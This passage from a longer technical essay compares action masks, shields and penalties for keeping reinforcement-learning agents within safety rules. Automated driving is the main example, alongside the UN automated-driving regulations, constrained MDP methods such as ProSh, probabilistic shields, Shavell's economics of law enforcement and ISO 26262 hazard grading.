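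Like a shield, a driving mask can avoid dead ends by allowing a manoeuvre only if the software has also found a fallback, such as braking in the lane, that the car can carry out afterwards. If no new manoeuvre passes the next check, the car carries out the fallback it has already verified. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff used a verified fail-safe controller when the agent had no safe action.

A lane change needs a fallback throughout. *Automated Lane Change Strategy using Proximal Policy Optimization-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the agent an extra action that aborts the change at any point and returns the car to its original lane. This works only if the original space is still free, and after two seconds another driver may have moved into it. The software therefore has to verify before the change begins that the car will always be able to finish or return safely, whatever the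 other vehicles do within their assumed limits. The paper's own safety module is meant only to reduce the chance of catastrophic actions.

Other drivers can also put the car in a position that its own mask would have prevented. Suppose someone cuts in 40 m ahead, also at 30 m/s, when the minimum distance is 79 m. A rule requiring a gap of at least 79 m at all times would already be broken, and no action could restore the gap at once. The RSS mask requires the car to brake when the gap is too small, so an action is still available. If the new front car immediately brakes at 8 m/s², the automated car can still avoid it by braking at 6 m/s², which requires an initial gap of only 39 m.

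If the automated system itself fails, the car needs a fallback that lasts longer than a few seconds. UN rules adopted in June 2026 distinguish systems that need a person ready to take over from systems that do not. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an account from a vehicle-security company, if that person does not respond, a car of the first type must bring itself to a safe and controlled state, which the rules call a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of proposed changes to the text, lists an amendment that replaced the older term "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is a sensible word because a car that has stopped in a tunnel or a fast lane is still a hazard.

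### Crossing a solid line

Suppose a van has broken down in front of a car, and a solid line separates the car from oncoming traffic. If a mask makes crossing the line unavailable under all circumstances, the car has to wait until someone moves the van, even if the car is blocking an ambulance.

The designer could instead leave the crossing available and penalise it. Suppose the agent loses 0.1 of reward for each second of delay, crossing the line carries a penalty of 20, and there is no discounting. The car then crosses whenever the expected saving is more than 200 seconds. It passes the broken-down van, but it also overtakes a tractor that would have delayed it by 300 seconds. Like the merchant's penalty for entering a danger area, this penalty is the same whatever the reason for the violation. The car also has no reason to move for the ambulance, because the ambulance's delay is not part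 of the car's reward.

A mask with exceptions can take the reason into account:

φ_cross = clear ∧ (blocked ∨ directed)

- *Clear* is true if the crossing passes the same test as a lane change, including the test for a fallback.
- *Blocked* is true if a stationary obstacle closes the lane.
- *Directed* is true if the police or an emergency vehicle requires the car to move aside and the law allows it to cross the line.

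Both exceptions require *Clear*, so neither permits a crossing that fails the collision test. If the sensors mistake a queue at traffic lights for a broken-down van, the car may cross the line unlawfully, but only when the software has found a safe path.

Under draft guidance for the new UN rules, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an automated system must have strategies to detect and respond to instructions such as "give way" or "move out of the way", which may come through lights, sirens, signs or audio messages. The manufacturer may also rely on remote intervention or let the police officer or other official drive the car. A remote operator could therefore set *directed* to true when the car cannot interpret the situation itself.

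Writing the exceptions for every country is harder. The UN rules on driver-assistance systems, as published on EUR-Lex, require designers to make system-initiated manoeuvres follow national traffic rules. According to the UN rules, full compliance might not be achievable because traffic rules are so complex and varied, and the driver's continued involvement is meant to compensate. A car without a driver has no such backup, so its exceptions must come from the software or a remote operator.

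The hardest case is when a pedestrian steps into the road too close for the car to stop, and an oncoming vehicle may reach the space across the centre line. Neither braking nor swerving is certain to avoid a collision, so a test that demands certainty rules out both and leaves the car deadlocked. To find the less dangerous action, the software needs a ranking of harms or an estimate of each collision's probability.

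### Which driving rules suit a mask and which suit a penalty

A mask suits a driving rule if breaking it could cause irreversible harm, the sensors can check it before the car acts, and the designer can list the exceptions. If the rule is about degree, and a small gain in one thing may justify a small loss in another, a penalty is more suitable.

| Rule | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not enter a gap that another vehicle could close | Mask | A mistake could kill, and the software can test the gap beforehand |
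| Do not accelerate when too close to the car ahead | Mask | Braking remains available |
| Do not drive through a red light | Mask with exceptions | A police officer may direct the car through |
| Do not cross a solid line | Mask with exceptions | The lane may be blocked |
| Avoid hard braking | Penalty | The car needs hard braking in an emergency |
| Avoid making other drivers slow down | Penalty | Joining a busy road often requires it |
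| Avoid unnecessary lane changes | Penalty | The cost is small, and "unnecessary" is hard to define |

Masking hard braking for comfort can make a car less safe. If the designer limited braking to 3 m/s², the minimum following distance in the earlier example would rise from 79 to 119 m. The car would also lose the harder braking that prevented a crash when another driver cut in. A penalty for hard braking encourages a smooth ride but leaves the emergency stop available.

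A mask must also allow some manoeuvres that inconvenience other drivers. The draft UN rules forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic, but the proposed guidance recorded by GlobalAutoRegs says normal interaction does not violate this requirement. Its examples include using a slip road and waiting at a turn, both of which may make other drivers adjust their speed. A mask that blocked every manoeuvre likely to slow someone else down could leave the car stuck at the end of a slip road, where it would disrupt traffic more.

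*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* divides the rules in this way at road junctions. It uses predictions of other vehicles' movements to restrict the agent's actions and prevent collisions, while the agent learns to minimise how much the surrounding traffic has to brake. If the designer sets the penalty for making others brake too low or too high, the car may cut in too readily or wait too long, but the restrictions to prevent collisions still apply.

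Even a ban on collisions needs a definition of what the car must not hit. Sentient Futures proposed including animals among the "other road users" in the UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), some experts asked whether automated cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later meeting. A mask that protected insects as strictly as pedestrians would leave a car with few permitted manoeuvres wherever insects were common. A penalty for hitting small animals lets the car brake for them when the road behind is clear, without forcing it to swerve.

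### What regulators and companies require

The UN's vehicle rules were at different stages in October 2026:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | In force since 22 January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Approval of vehicles with automated driving systems | Not yet in force |
| Global Technical Regulation | Common technical requirements for automated driving systems | Adopted in June 2026, with each country deciding how to incorporate it |
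| Guidance document | How to interpret the new rules | Draft, with possible adoption in March 2027 |

The text of UN Regulation 157 reproduced by MarkLines allows an automated lane-keeping system to operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier separating opposing traffic. The original version also limited the speed to 60 km/h. While active, the system must manage every situation, including failures. The road restrictions make this easier because designers do not have to allow for a cyclist or an oncoming car in the lane.

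Regulation 185 covers automated driving much more broadly. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the new framework would enter into force in about a month, but the United Nations' formal notice (2026) gives a later date for Regulation 185. Countries have six months from the notice's date, 30 July 2026, to object, so the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

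The Global Technical Regulation follows a different procedure. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, each country that has signed the relevant agreement starts its own process to adopt all or part of the regulation. A country that cannot do so must explain why. The guidance document is still unfinished, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) records a plan to consider it in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027.

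According to UN News, the new rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must show that it poses no unreasonable risk, run an audited safety management system, monitor its performance on the road and record safety-relevant data. According to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the negotiations, the drafts rely more on these measures and on a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) than on strict pass-or-fail tests. EU law on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, similarly requires documents showing that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" in the relevant scenarios.

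These requirements cover the result and the evidence, and a manufacturer could try to meet them with a mask, a penalty or both. A mask makes part of the safety case easier to write, because the manufacturer can state exactly which manoeuvres the planner can never choose. The manufacturer would still have to justify the assumptions, for example by measuring how hard its cars brake on wet roads. Monitoring on the road can show when an assumption is wrong, such as when cars in front brake harder than 8 m/s².

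The public description of RSS is one company's account of how to check a driving system. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call RSS a "white-box" model, meaning that people can inspect and interpret its rules. They also describe a system designed to follow those rules and to work in millions of cars. Their 2017 paper is evidence of what Mobileye proposed then, not of which checks companies now apply to their learned planners.

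Approval under the UN rules would not settle whether a particular system is safe enough. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, says in its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the regulations are the beginning of an evolving framework rather than the definitive validation of the technology.

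## Choosing between penalty and prevention by level of risk

A penalty lets some violations happen, while a mask blocks some actions that would have been useful and harmless. To compare these losses, let v_P be the share of episodes with a violation under a penalty and v_M the share under a mask. Let H be the harm from one violation and C the average cost per episode of the useful actions that the mask blocks. Prevention pays if

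(v_P − v_M) · H > C

Suppose violations occur in 1% of episodes with a penalty and 0.01% with a mask, and blocking actions reduces value by 1 unit per episode. The mask prevents 0.0099 more violations per episode than the penalty, so it is worth using once the harm per violation exceeds 1 ÷ 0.0099, or about 101 units. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Prevention pays if the harm exceeds |
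|---|---|
| None | 101 |
| Violations under the penalty fall to 0.1% | 1,111 |
| Violations under the mask rise to 0.9% | 1,000 |
| Blocked actions cost 10 | 1,010 |
| Blocked actions cost 0.01 | 1.01 |

If violations are as common under the mask as under the penalty, no harm is large enough to justify the mask.

The penalty in the agent's reward need not equal H, which measures the damage. The penalty only has to outweigh what the agent gains by breaking the rule, after allowing for the chance and delay of detection. A penalty of 25 may be enough to deter an action that does 10,000 worth of harm.

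### Five criteria

Severity and reversibility determine H. If the robot waiter spills a drink, H is roughly the cost of cleaning the floor. If nobody can undo the harm, H includes everything the victim loses from then on.

Violations during training do harm only if the agent trains in the real world. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 4% of 5,000 training episodes and 0.1% of the next 100,000, which makes 200 violations during training and 100 afterwards. If it trains in the real world, all 300 do harm, and a mask with a violation rate of 0.01% and a blocking cost of 1 per episode is the better choice once H, the harm per violation, exceeds about 363. If it trains in a simulator, only the last 100 do harm, and the threshold rises to 1,111. Varricchione and colleagues mention cars and chemical processes as applications where agents must learn in the real environment.

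The better the software recognises unsafe actions beforehand, the lower both v_M and C can be. If the check is poor, the designer must either let some dangerous actions through or block many harmless ones.

Rightful exceptions to the rule add to C. If an exception arises in one episode in 50 and missing it means a loss of 200, the average loss is 4 per episode. If it arises in one episode in 10,000, the average loss is 0.02. The designer can avoid this loss by writing the exception into the mask, if the sensors can detect it.

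The last criterion is how much people lose when the mask blocks a harmless action. A guest who waits a minute for a beer loses little, but a patient whose ambulance cannot get past a stopped car may lose a great deal.

A designer should also count the cost of building the mask. If the mask needs a model of the environment that costs 50,000, this adds 0.5 per episode over 100,000 episodes, but only 0.005 if a large fleet runs ten million. Prevention is therefore easier to justify for widely used systems.

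All these numbers are estimates, and small errors matter when the harm is grave. If H is 1,000,000, a violation rate of 0.02% instead of 0.01% adds 100 to the expected harm per episode. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, the designer needs about 30,000 independent episodes without a violation.

### Harms that should not have a price

The inequality assigns a finite value to every harm, including a death. Many people would reject this for two reasons. First, it lets small benefits add up without limit. If a mask delays each car journey by a minute, ten million journeys add up to 19 years of delay, and with enough journeys the delay will outweigh any finite value of a life. Second, the passengers who save a minute without the mask are not the people who die.

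A defender of the inequality can reply that no design removes all risk, so a designer who refuses to give H a value still has to choose how much risk to accept. If H is infinite, the inequality favours any mask that prevents a single violation, even if it stops the car from driving at all.

The designer could instead fix a maximum probability of harm and look for the most useful agent within that limit. The choice of limit still implies a penalty for harm. Suppose that raising the limit from 0.1% to 0.2% would gain 5 units of reward per episode. A designer who refuses to raise it is treating one instance of harm as at least as bad as losing 5,000 units of reward (5 ÷ 0.001).

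The reply shows that designers cannot avoid trade-offs, but it does not show that they should leave those trade-offs to the agent. Under a penalty, the agent can break the rule whenever it expects the gain to outweigh the penalty. With a mask or a limit on probability, people decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and others can inspect and challenge that decision. This is a reason to choose prevention for grave harms even when the two sides of the inequality are close.

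### A budget for average cost

A constrained MDP gives actions a cost as well as a reward and sets a budget, d, for the total. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

E[Σ γ_c^t · c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d

Here c(s_t, a_t) is the cost of the action at step t, γ_c is the discount factor for costs, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The designer doesn't have to decide how much reward one unit of cost is worth.

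The limit applies only to the average. A budget of 10 allows a cost of 10 in every episode, but it also allows 99 episodes at no cost and one at a cost of 1,000.

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example with a cost budget of 0.5. The best policy within that budget takes a costly action half the time and a cautious one otherwise, for an average cost of exactly 0.5. A classic shield would block the costly action altogether. That is needlessly strict if the cost is wear on a motor, but if the cost is an injury, the best policy would hurt someone half the time.

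The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is the Lagrangian method, the self-adjusting penalty already described for lane changes. It cannot guarantee that the agent is within the budget at any particular time. ProSh is an alternative that also limits the agent during training:

1. The agent keeps track of how much of its budget remains.
2. It proposes a probability for each action, along with a budget for what follows.
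3. A neural network called the cost critic estimates the lowest expected cost that can follow each action.
4. If the proposal exceeds the remaining budget, the shield mixes in the action that the critic rates safest, with just enough probability to bring the average down.

Suppose the remaining budget is 0.5, and the expected cost is 0.8 for the proposal and 0.2 for the safest action. Ignoring discounting, the shield follows the proposal half the time and takes the safest action the other half, for an average expected cost of 0.5.

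Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if the starting budget covers the safest course of action, the expected cost is at most

d + 2Δ / (1 − γ_c)

where Δ is the critic's largest error. This can be a loose limit. With an error of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, the second term is 10, as large as the whole budget in four of the six tasks they tested. The designer can start with a smaller budget to leave a margin, but will not usually know how large the critic's error is.

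ProSh was tested with three training runs per task. It stayed within the budget throughout in two running tasks and after a few steps in two circling tasks. In two tasks where a robot had to pass hazards to reach a goal, ProSh's average cost was within the budget, but the spread between runs extended above it. A Lagrangian version of the TD3 algorithm exceeded the budget in all six tasks. PPO-Saute, a more cautious method, stayed within the budget but earned very little reward in the two goal tasks.

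Hamel-De le Court and colleagues overstate some of the ProSh results by describing them as "absolute safety". They measured whether the average cost stayed below 10, so individual episodes may have exceeded that limit.

### A limit on the probability of harm

A probabilistic shield limits the chance that the agent ever reaches an unsafe state. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) prove that their shield keeps this chance at or below a chosen probability p during and after training. The designer has to know the safety dynamics, meaning the probability of every change that affects safety.

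Software first calculates β(s), the lowest possible chance of eventually reaching an unsafe state from state s. This is 1 if s is already unsafe, and otherwise

β(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · β(s′)

The software must not underestimate β, so it uses a method that slightly overestimates it. The agent starts with an allowance of p. Whenever it acts, it assigns each possible next state an allowance of at least that state's β. The average of these allowances, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, must not exceed the current allowance.

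Suppose a robot has an allowance of 5% and can take a shortcut past a staircase with a 4% chance of falling. If it does not fall, it can stay completely safe from then on. The shield permits the shortcut, but the robot's allowance afterwards is only 0.01 ÷ 0.96, or about 1%. If it comes to a second staircase with the same risk, it may take that shortcut with a probability of about 26% at most. Its total chance of falling is then

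0.04 + 0.96 × 0.26 × 0.04 ≈ 0.05

The shield counts the risk the robot has already taken, so the total cannot creep past the limit one shortcut at a time.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in six small environments with limits between 0.1% and 5%, and it kept the agent within the limit in all of them. In two, the agent had to get past lava, and each move had a 4% chance of going in the wrong direction. The agent without a shield immediately learned the direct but risky route, while the shielded agent took longer to find a safer one. Agents trained with two methods for constrained MDPs also learned to respect the limit but earned less reward.

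The largest test was a version of Pac-Man whose safety model had more than 100,000 states, even without the coins. The game is still far simpler than a real street. If the safety dynamics are unknown, the agent may commit violations while someone collects the data to estimate those dynamics.

A designer should also check what period the limit covers. In one test, the limit was 5% per episode, and training lasted 25,000 steps in episodes of at most 100 steps. That is at least 250 episodes, so the limit allowed an average of 12 or 13 violations during training alone.

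Other shields learn to estimate the risk instead of requiring a complete model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies this to options, which are actions that last several steps, such as driving to the next junction. The shield learns the probability of completing a whole option safely from safety signals that cover one step ahead. Ascari and colleagues report that training in navigation tasks was considerably safer than with a shield that checks single steps, and that task performance was similar. The protection depends on the accuracy of the learned estimate, which is likely to be least reliable in situations that were rare in training.

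### Masking the gravest rules and penalising the rest

A designer can also combine both methods, masking the gravest rules and penalising violations of the others:

A′(s) = A(s) ∩ {a : φ_a is true}  and  R′ = R − Σ r_i · v_i

The conditions φ_a contain only the gravest rules, and each violation v_i of a lesser rule i costs the agent r_i.

The agent cannot break a masked rule, whatever the rewards and penalties, so the designer does not have to weigh a collision against a late arrival. Only masking removes actions, so only masked rules can leave the agent with no action available. The designer has to check that this never happens, which is a good reason to mask few rules.

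| Design | What it promises | What the promise depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone | The best policy obeys the rule | Compliance is possible, and the penalty exceeds the expected gain from every violation |
| Constrained MDP with a Lagrangian method | Average cost within the budget after training | Training succeeds |
| ProSh | Average cost within the budget plus a margin, during and after training | The critic's error is small |
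| Probabilistic shield | The chance of reaching an unsafe state is at most p | The safety dynamics are correct |
| Mask or classic shield | The agent never takes a forbidden action | The sensors, rules and assumed effects are correct |
| Mask with penalties | "Never" for the masked rules, no guarantee for the others | The conditions for a mask |

Krasowski and colleagues similarly advise matching the type of safety guarantee to the task. They consider soft constraints, such as penalties, promising where unsafe actions do no major damage. They recommend probabilistic methods when nobody can set firm bounds on disturbances or measurement errors, and hard guarantees when failure would be disastrous.

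### Fences and fines in law enforcement

Legislators face the same choice. In economics, Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classified methods of enforcement by the kind of sanction, who takes action and when. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, follows the same outline and distinguishes three times at which the law can intervene:

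- Before the act, by preventing it. A fence around a reservoir keeps polluters out, much as a mask removes an action.
- After the act, whether or not harm follows. A hotel without sprinklers pays a fine even if there is no fire. A normative restraining bolt works this way.
- After harm has occurred, as when a victim sues for damages. The equivalent for an agent is a penalty for a collision but not for a near miss.

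Shavell argues that the best choice depends on information, how well sanctions work, and cost. If the state knows less about a danger than the people who create it, it should intervene later, because harm is evidence of danger. If the state knows more, for example that an insecticide causes cancer, it may do better to ban the product. By this reasoning, a designer should mask actions known in advance to be dangerous and penalise those whose danger only experience will reveal.

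Sanctions work poorly when offenders are hard to catch or cannot pay. Shavell gives the example of an act that brings a person a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the person should not do it. A sanction imposed only when harm occurs deters the person only if they have at least 500 to lose, because a 10% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. If the law reliably fines the act itself, a fine of 50 is enough.

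Learning agents have a similar limit when the training software caps each penalty, for instance at 10. If a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre has a 1% chance of ending in a collision, penalising only collisions gives an average penalty of at most 0.1 per manoeuvre. The designer should penalise the manoeuvre itself if the sensors can detect it, because that penalty can be 10 every time.

Shavell's example of prevention that costs too much is putting a police officer in every car to stop the driver from speeding or making improper turns. This objection is much weaker for automated cars, because software can check each manoeuvre at little extra cost. Writing and testing the check costs more, but the manufacturer can spread that cost over the whole fleet.

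A law can deter people who have never been fined, because they can read about the penalty, but an agent that learns by trial and error discovers a penalty by incurring it. This important difference makes the case for prevention stronger for an agent learning in the real world than for a person facing the same rule.

Shavell also supports wider use of fines equal to the harm, raised to allow for the chance that the harm goes undiscovered. For a harm of 100 with a 50% chance of discovery, the fine would be 200, so a person would expect to pay 100 on average and would commit the act only if it were worth more than that to them. This makes sense when a valuable act can justify a small harm. But people reject this kind of pricing for grave harms, and Shavell's measure of welfare leaves out who gains and who loses. He argues that taxes and public welfare can deal with inequality, and insurance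 with risk, but none of these can compensate someone who has died.

The law often combines prevention and sanctions. A restaurant must install sprinklers, and it may also have to pay damages if oily rags in a cupboard cause a fire. Regulators can check for sprinklers but not for every rag. Shavell notes that following safety regulations does not generally protect a business from being sued. A designer could likewise penalise harm even when the mask permitted the action that led to it. The agent would then have a reason to avoid dangers that the mask's conditions don't cover.

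### How the car industry grades hazards

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, offers a way to rank hazards without putting a price on them. Engineers consider a malfunction in a particular driving situation and grade it on three scales:

- Severity, from 1 (light or moderate injuries) to 3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
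- Exposure, from 1 (the driving situation is very rare) to 4 (it is common).
- Controllability, from 1 (nearly everyone could avoid the harm) to 3 (fewer than 90% of drivers or other people involved could).

The standard combines the grades in a table, but adding them gives the same result. A total of 10 requires the strictest level of development and testing, called ASIL D. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 correspond to levels C, B and A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. (Each scale also has a grade of 0, for hazards that need no special level.)

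Suppose a fault could steer a car into an occupied motorway lane. Engineers might grade this 3 for severity and 4 for exposure. If at least 90% of drivers could correct the steering in time, controllability is 2 and the level is C. Without a driver, controllability is probably 3 and the level rises to D, even if the fault is no more likely.

Exposure and controllability affect how often a malfunction leads to harm, and severity corresponds to H. The standard has no equivalent of C, the loss from blocking useful actions, so it can indicate how much protection a hazard needs but not whether a particular mask blocks too much.

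ISO 26262 also does not specify whether to use a mask or a penalty. It covers malfunctions, while a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards such as a planner that works as intended but chooses a bad gap. But ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a safety requirement between independent parts, developing one to level D and the other under ordinary quality management. This suits a learned planner with a separate mask, because engineers can concentrate the strictest testing on the mask, which is much easier to inspect than a neural network.

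### Four cases

The table applies the five criteria to three examples used so far and to a breach of courtesy, in which the robot waiter interrupts a conversation to offer a drink.

| | Alcohol for a minor | Tank overflow | Unsafe lane change | Breach of courtesy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | Serious, and sometimes irreversible | Usually repairable damage | May kill | Slight, and an apology helps |
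| Learning in the real world | Partly, because faces and lighting vary | Avoidable, because the tank is easy to simulate | Mostly avoidable, but simulated drivers differ from real ones | Likely, because people are hard to simulate |
| Recognising the action beforehand | Only as reliable as the age check | Reliable if the limits on the flow are correct | Depends on assumptions about other drivers | Difficult |
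| Rightful exceptions | Very few | Very few | Few, mainly when every option is dangerous | Many, such as a fire or a guest who is waving |
| Loss from blocking a harmless action | An adult waits for a drink | The tank holds slightly less | Delay or a missed exit | Guests go without service |
| Suitable design | Mask, with a person to check doubtful ages | Mask or shield | Mask with a verified fallback, plus penalties for discomfort | Penalty |

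A penalty is the better choice for the breach of courtesy on every criterion except real-world learning. Suppose a penalty leaves an interruption in 5% of episodes and a mask reduces this to 1%, but the mask also stops the robot from approaching many guests who want a drink. If an interruption does 1 unit of harm and the lost service does 0.5 units per episode, the mask prevents an average of 0.04 units of harm per episode but causes 0.5.

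An overflow of the tank may only wet the floor, so severity alone would favour a penalty. But the software can easily recognise the danger, and the mask gives up only a few litres of capacity, both of which favour prevention. If the lost capacity is worth 0.01 per episode, then at the violation rates from the first example, prevention is better once the harm from an overflow exceeds about 1.

Serving alcohol to minors is harmful enough to favour a mask, but the age check may be unreliable, and making it stricter would turn away more adults. The designer can largely resolve this conflict by having staff check anyone whose age the camera is unsure about. The mask then misses fewer children, and adults who would have been refused wait about a minute instead.

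The lane change is harder because better sensors cannot show what another driver will do next. Any gap small enough for busy traffic therefore leaves some risk of a fatal collision. The designer could limit that risk with a probabilistic shield, but someone would first have to estimate how often drivers speed up or brake late. People would still have to decide what probability of a death is acceptable.

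The criteria conflict most sharply when the harm is disastrous and nobody can recognise the dangerous action in advance. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that methods offering hard guarantees need a model of everything relevant to safety. Suppose nobody can model a chemical reactor well enough to say which actions might cause an explosion. A mask would have no reliable conditions to check, and under a penalty the agent would learn about explosions by causing one. The designer could limit the agent to a range of temperatures and pressures that engineers already understand, or leave the reactor to its existing controls.
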